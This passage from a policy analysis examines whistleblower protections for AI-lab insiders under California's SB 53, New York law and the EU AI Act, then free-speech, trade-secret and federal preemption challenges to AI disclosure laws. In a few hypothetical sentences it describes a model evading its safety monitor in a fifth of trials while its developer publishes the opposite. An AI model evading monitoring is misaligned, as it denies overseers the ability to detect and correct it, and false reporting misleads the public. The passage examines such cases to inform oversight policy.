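The engineer's biggest problem may be trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, and the company could argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets. SB 53 has no such exception for covered employees. Since 2016, a federal law has prevented companies from suing people under trade-secret law for confidentially giving a secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't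 clearly stop companies from firing them. The engineer could lower his risk by telling the Attorney General where to find the results instead of sending them.

The contract evaluator's protection depends on who employs her. If she works for an independent testing organisation, section 1102.5 bars that organisation from punishing her but doesn't stop the developer from ending the contract or suing over a non-disclosure agreement. Ganz and Koch report that lawmakers cut protection for such organisations from SB 53 at the last minute. They warn that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep evaluators from taking their concerns to its board, a regulator or the public.

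She is in a better position if a staffing agency placed her at the developer's office, because section 1102.5 also binds a "client employer", which broadly means a business that uses workers from a labour contractor for its usual work.

A self-employed evaluator could argue that she is legally an employee. The Labor Code presumes that someone who does paid work is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business. An AI developer that routinely tests its own models might struggle to show that. Ganz and Koch also think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors, but an evaluator who relied on that argument would be risking her livelihood.

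Anyone may call the Attorney General's hotline, and a court might refuse to enforce a contract that hid illegal conduct from the state. But an evaluator should not have to rely on a court doing so. The developer would mainly object that, if she were protected, it could no longer safely share secrets with outsiders. That is a reasonable concern about leaks to the press, but a poor reason to stop her from reporting confidentially to the Attorney General.

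### What New York adds

In May 2025 the RAISE bill still included protections for employees who reported serious risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final Act has no such section, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that it does not limit existing legal rights, so workers can still use section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

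Governor Hochul signed a major expansion of section 740, New York's whistleblower law, in October 2021. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) reports that the expansion extended coverage to former employees and independent contractors. The law now protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer is breaking the law, or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths required.

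If the three insiders worked in New York, the researcher and the sales engineer could therefore report either a false summary or a dangerous model, and so could the evaluator if she were self-employed. JD Supra's *Employers Beware* quotes a definition of contractors that covers people who carry out work for the employer's business but excludes those who are employers themselves, so a testing organisation with its own staff would not qualify.

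A worker may tell a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include courts, government agencies, law enforcement and elected bodies, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021), so the uncertainty about Congress does not arise. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when she reasonably believes her supervisor would destroy the evidence.

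New York also spells out the remedies that SB 53 leaves vague. According to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*, they include punitive damages, a $10,000 civil penalty and front pay (the wages a worker would have gone on to earn). Workers have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. As written, the law is better than California's for almost everyone except a covered employee. But much of the industry's safety staff works in and around San Francisco, where section 740 is unlikely to help them.

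### Europe's conditional right to go public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, it has covered breaches of that Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so all three insiders would qualify if they worked in the EU. To be protected, they would need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. A non-disclosure agreement cannot take these rights away. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had a different and justified reason.

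The false summary is harder to report under the AI Act, because the Act does not itself require developers to publish a summary. A whistleblower would have to connect it to a duty that the Act does impose, perhaps by arguing that the provider gave the AI Office the same false information or did not properly assess the risk. A warning about a dangerous model is easier to connect to such a duty, since providers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk. In California, by contrast, most employees can report a false statement but not a danger that breaks no law.

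The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language without giving their names, and officials can send them questions and progress updates through an encrypted inbox.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the European channel if they can't find expert officials at home. This would be risky for an employee in San Francisco, whose best protection would be to stay anonymous. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would not normally stop a Californian employer from firing her. SB 53's list includes a federal authority but no foreign one, and section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law.

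The directive protects a person who tells the public in any of these situations:

- She reported to the authorities, and they took no appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

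So a researcher in Paris who reported a breach to the AI Office on 1 March could normally go to a newspaper in June if the office had done nothing.

| Insider | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Violations and catastrophic dangers, to officials or inside the company | Violations and dangers, to a supervisor or public body | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or authorities; sometimes to the public |
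| Sales engineer | Violations only | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Contract evaluator | Uncertain; depends on who employs her | Same as the researcher if self-employed | Same as the researcher |

### Has anyone used these channels?

No report by a covered employee under SB 53 seems to have become public in 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody made one, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General's first annual summary, which SB 53 requires from 1 January 2027, may give the total number of reports.

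Distrust of officials could keep the number of reports low. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier laboratory employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. All respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. But an employee deciding whether to risk her career would reasonably ask whether the official could follow a technical explanation. The Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

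The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would reduce the differences between states, but it does not appear to have become law as of December 2026. According to Luskin, it would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry, with no threshold of deaths or dollars. A good-faith report of a possible violation or security weakness would be enough for protection, and companies could not force workers into arbitration. As introduced, the bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, so even this bill would not protect someone who went to the press.

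### Should the law protect employees who tell the public?

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate public warnings if those routes failed.

The case for letting employees warn the public is strongest when officials can't or won't act, for example because a company with a dangerous model has broken no law. Publicity might then be the only pressure left. People exposed to the danger also have a claim to know about it, whether or not an official finds the warning convincing.

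But a leak can't be undone. A worried employee might publish a model's answers to questions about pathogens, or the steps it took to evade its monitor, and so help attackers. She may not be able to judge which details are dangerous. Companies might also respond to leaks by showing test results to fewer employees, so fewer would be able to notice a problem.

American law already accepts some of this risk for government workers. In 2003 the federal air marshal Robert MacLean learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert, to save money on hotels. He complained to his supervisor and to the inspector general's office without result, then told a reporter. The disclosure could have helped hijackers choose flights, but it also led members of Congress to protest, and the agency dropped the plan before it took effect. The agency later fired MacLean,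 arguing that he had disclosed sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

New York goes further for health-care workers, who may take concerns about unsafe patient care to the news media. Disclosing a hospital's poor care seldom shows others how to cause harm, so that law is a weaker precedent for AI.

The European conditions are a better model for California. An employee would be protected if she went public after the Attorney General had failed to act for 90 days, or at once if she reasonably believed that many lives were in imminent danger. California should also require her to take reasonable care to leave out technical details that could help an attacker. The San Francisco researcher could then tell a newspaper that the model had evaded monitoring in a fifth of the trials and that the company had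 published the opposite, but not how the model did it.

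## Could courts or Congress undo the disclosure duties?

Neither the courts nor Congress has overturned SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But a developer could argue that compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech or takes its trade secrets, and Congress can override state laws. xAI has made both constitutional arguments against AB 2013, California's training-data law, and the first ruling went against it. The leading bill in Congress, as introduced, would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act but keep most of their publication requirements.

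### When may a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

1. If the law covers commercial speech and requires only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, the state must show that the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court set this test in 1985, in a case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not warn clients that they might owe court costs.
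2. For other commercial speech, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without burdening much more speech than necessary.
3. For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

Commercial speech usually means advertising, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also applies the term to some facts that help people decide whether to do business with a company.

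On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The court let the state require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to the duties to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, and found both probably unconstitutional. The risk reports would have required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

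The ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. The dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions figures too, because he did not think facts become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that this disagreement could lead a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review the case.

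### Which SB 53 documents are plain facts?

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds, but the climate ruling suggests which parts would be hardest to defend.

| What a developer must publish | Fact or opinion? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Fact | Low |
| Test results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Mostly fact | Low |
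| Framework describing thresholds, safeguards and procedures | Facts about company rules, mixed with judgment | Moderate |
| Conclusions about catastrophic risk | Mostly prediction and opinion | Higher |
| Justification for changing the framework | Mostly opinion | Higher |

A test score is a fact about a company's product, much as an emissions figure is a fact about its factories. But to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, a company must predict what attackers will do and decide how much danger to accept, so that conclusion is more like the climate-risk reports.

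California would have a good reply. SB 53 requires developers to summarise only the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, and what a company concluded is a matter of fact. The climate law, by contrast, would have made companies produce predictions within a framework set by the state. Letting developers write their own frameworks therefore makes SB 53 easier to defend in court, although it also makes it weak as a disclosure law.

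The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also very strong, but it might not be enough under strict scrutiny. In the climate case, the court held that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring companies to discuss climate risk. A court could similarly hold that the state could have required safer models instead of disclosure. That would be an odd result, because lawmakers chose disclosure as the lighter burden on companies.

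Another difficulty is that SB 53 is meant to protect people who may never use the model. The district court in xAI's case accepted AB 2013 partly because the disclosed facts would help people decide whether to use a company's model, according to the ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. California would probably have to defend SB 53's disclosures as information for customers and investors. Bystanders have at least as strong a moral claim to know about a catastrophic risk, but the commercial-speech cases give less support to disclosures made for them.

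If lawmakers strengthen SB 53, a standard form that asks for the names of tests and their scores would be fairly easy to defend, but a duty to publish the probability of a catastrophe would carry more legal risk. The state would also need evidence that disclosure works. The Ninth Circuit faulted California for providing no evidence that reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce those emissions.

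If a court did strike down one part of SB 53, the rest could survive, because the California Legislature made its provisions severable.

### xAI's suit over training data

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Mondaq reports that xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law compelled speech, took the company's property without compensation and was too vague.

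In its motion to block AB 2013, xAI argued that the law was vague on its face and that it violated the company's speech and property rights "as applied to xAI". If xAI won on vagueness, the state could therefore be stopped from enforcing the law against anyone. A win on speech or property would protect only xAI at first, though its competitors would surely bring similar claims.

On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that it probably compelled only commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to MLex (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim but not a likelihood, and that he had too little information to go further.

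xAI appealed. Outside groups filed briefs supporting California, including the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit publisher. It argued that AB 2013 asks for neutral facts and not for opinions about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited the climate ruling and another that upheld a law on drug prices. They do not appear to have issued a decision yet, so the March ruling stands.

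A win for California would help it defend the factual parts of SB 53, but would not settle whether it can require risk assessments, because AB 2013 doesn't require developers to predict anything. A broad win for xAI on free-speech grounds would seriously weaken California's defense of SB 53. If a state can't make a company disclose roughly how much data it used to train a model, it may struggle to make the company disclose how the model did on a test of its weapons-related capabilities.

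### Can a trade secret block publication?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides. The company could claim compensation if the agency disclosed data submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data knowing the agency might later disclose them.

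Courts can put a company's property rights ahead of public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, because the manufacturers treated their recipes as trade secrets.

xAI argues that AB 2013 destroys the value of its datasets by making it describe them to competitors. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports. xAI could still win on this point if it gives the court more specific evidence.

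The argument would be much weaker against SB 53, which lets a developer redact trade secrets. The developer could hardly complain that the state had forced it to reveal one. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, though it exempts a few kinds of system, such as those used only for security. SB 53's redaction clause makes the published documents less useful, but it also protects the Act from this kind of lawsuit.

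### The president's order against state AI laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given them the power. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" can also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

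The main test of the order so far has been in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but they show the federal government can pressure a state without winning in court. The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

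In July the Federal Trade Commission also sought comments on a proposed policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to SB 53, whatever a court decided about Colorado's law, because no comparable federal scheme covers catastrophic AI risk.

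### What the proposals in Congress would do

Congress has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) lists principles on subjects such as child safety and electricity costs, but no duty to publish information about catastrophic risk.

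In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments and undergo audits every six months. But these federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the draft would override, so Congress could make xAI's lawsuit irrelevant.

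The draft met opposition from both sides. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates rejected it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft was then split into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), reached the House on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

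On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not endorsed the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

| Proposal | Publication by developers | Reports to government | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No federal duty | No federal duty | Blocked |
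| White House principles, March 2026 | No duty listed | No duty listed | Blocked if too burdensome |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Kept, but only for three years unless renewed | Incidents go to federal and state regulators | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Kept, with published audit reports and a public register added | Go to the Commerce Department; state attorneys general may opt in | Blocked |
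| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Kept and expanded | Expanded incident reporting | Blocked only if weaker |

None of these proposals would replace publication with confidential reports to a federal agency. The first two could have removed both.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes broad preemption less likely. But they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If neither side can enact its preferred bill, the state laws will remain in force.

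### How California could accept a federal standard

SB 53 itself lets Cal OES designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

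A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare this to Cal OES. If it follows the standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section. If it doesn't, it violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer. But the Attorney General may not learn of the violation if the developer reports incidents only to the federal government. The state's annual summary of incidents could also become nearly empty, because it covers only those that Cal OES has reviewed.

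The clause does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so Cal OES could not use it to end publication. Nor would it necessarily make incident reports more secret. California exempts all the incident reports it holds from public records requests, while reports held by a federal agency would be subject to the Freedom of Information Act unless Congress exempted them.

Federal contracts could also limit what companies must publish, without any action by Congress. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract required a company to keep a model's test results secret, for example, the company could argue that it no longer had to publish a summary of them.

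### One national rule, but which one?

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws raise costs and slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

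Those figures cover AI laws of every kind. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier developers, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's disclosure rules. A better argument for a national law is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state, so people in Ohio have as much reason as Californians to want this information. The federal government also has experts on weapons and cyberattacks whom few states could match.

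That does not make SB 53 a good national law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, identifies four things it lacks:

- a systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments;
- minimum standards for those commitments;
- a way for an agency to update the rules;
- emergency powers if a company discovers a serious danger.

The strongest reason not to copy SB 53 may be that Congress is slow to correct laws. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a law fairly quickly, whereas Congress may take years even when its members broadly agree. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the whole country could be stuck with the bill's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

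The FRONTIER Act would address most of these objections. It would require annual audits, let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As summarised, its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and stolen weights even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The Act would also consider a company's spending on AI when determining which companies it covers, which could bring in well-funded laboratories with relatively low sales.

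But the official could raise the coverage thresholds, not lower them. If a smaller model became dangerous, Congress would have to act, and the bill as introduced would stop the states from acting first. Trahan's November version would be better because states could still add protections. It could also produce difficult lawsuits, since a state might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but define them more narrowly. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

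### The EU's 2026 amendments

The EU's amendments of July 2026 did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so their developers' duties remain in place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions outside the US and China. As of 30 July, the EU was the only one of the 20 that legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

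European law would not necessarily keep this information public if courts or Congress undid the American laws. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere but provide different documentation in each market. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a full Model Report and publish almost nothing. Europeans would lose information too, because they now rely largely on the frameworks that American law requires.
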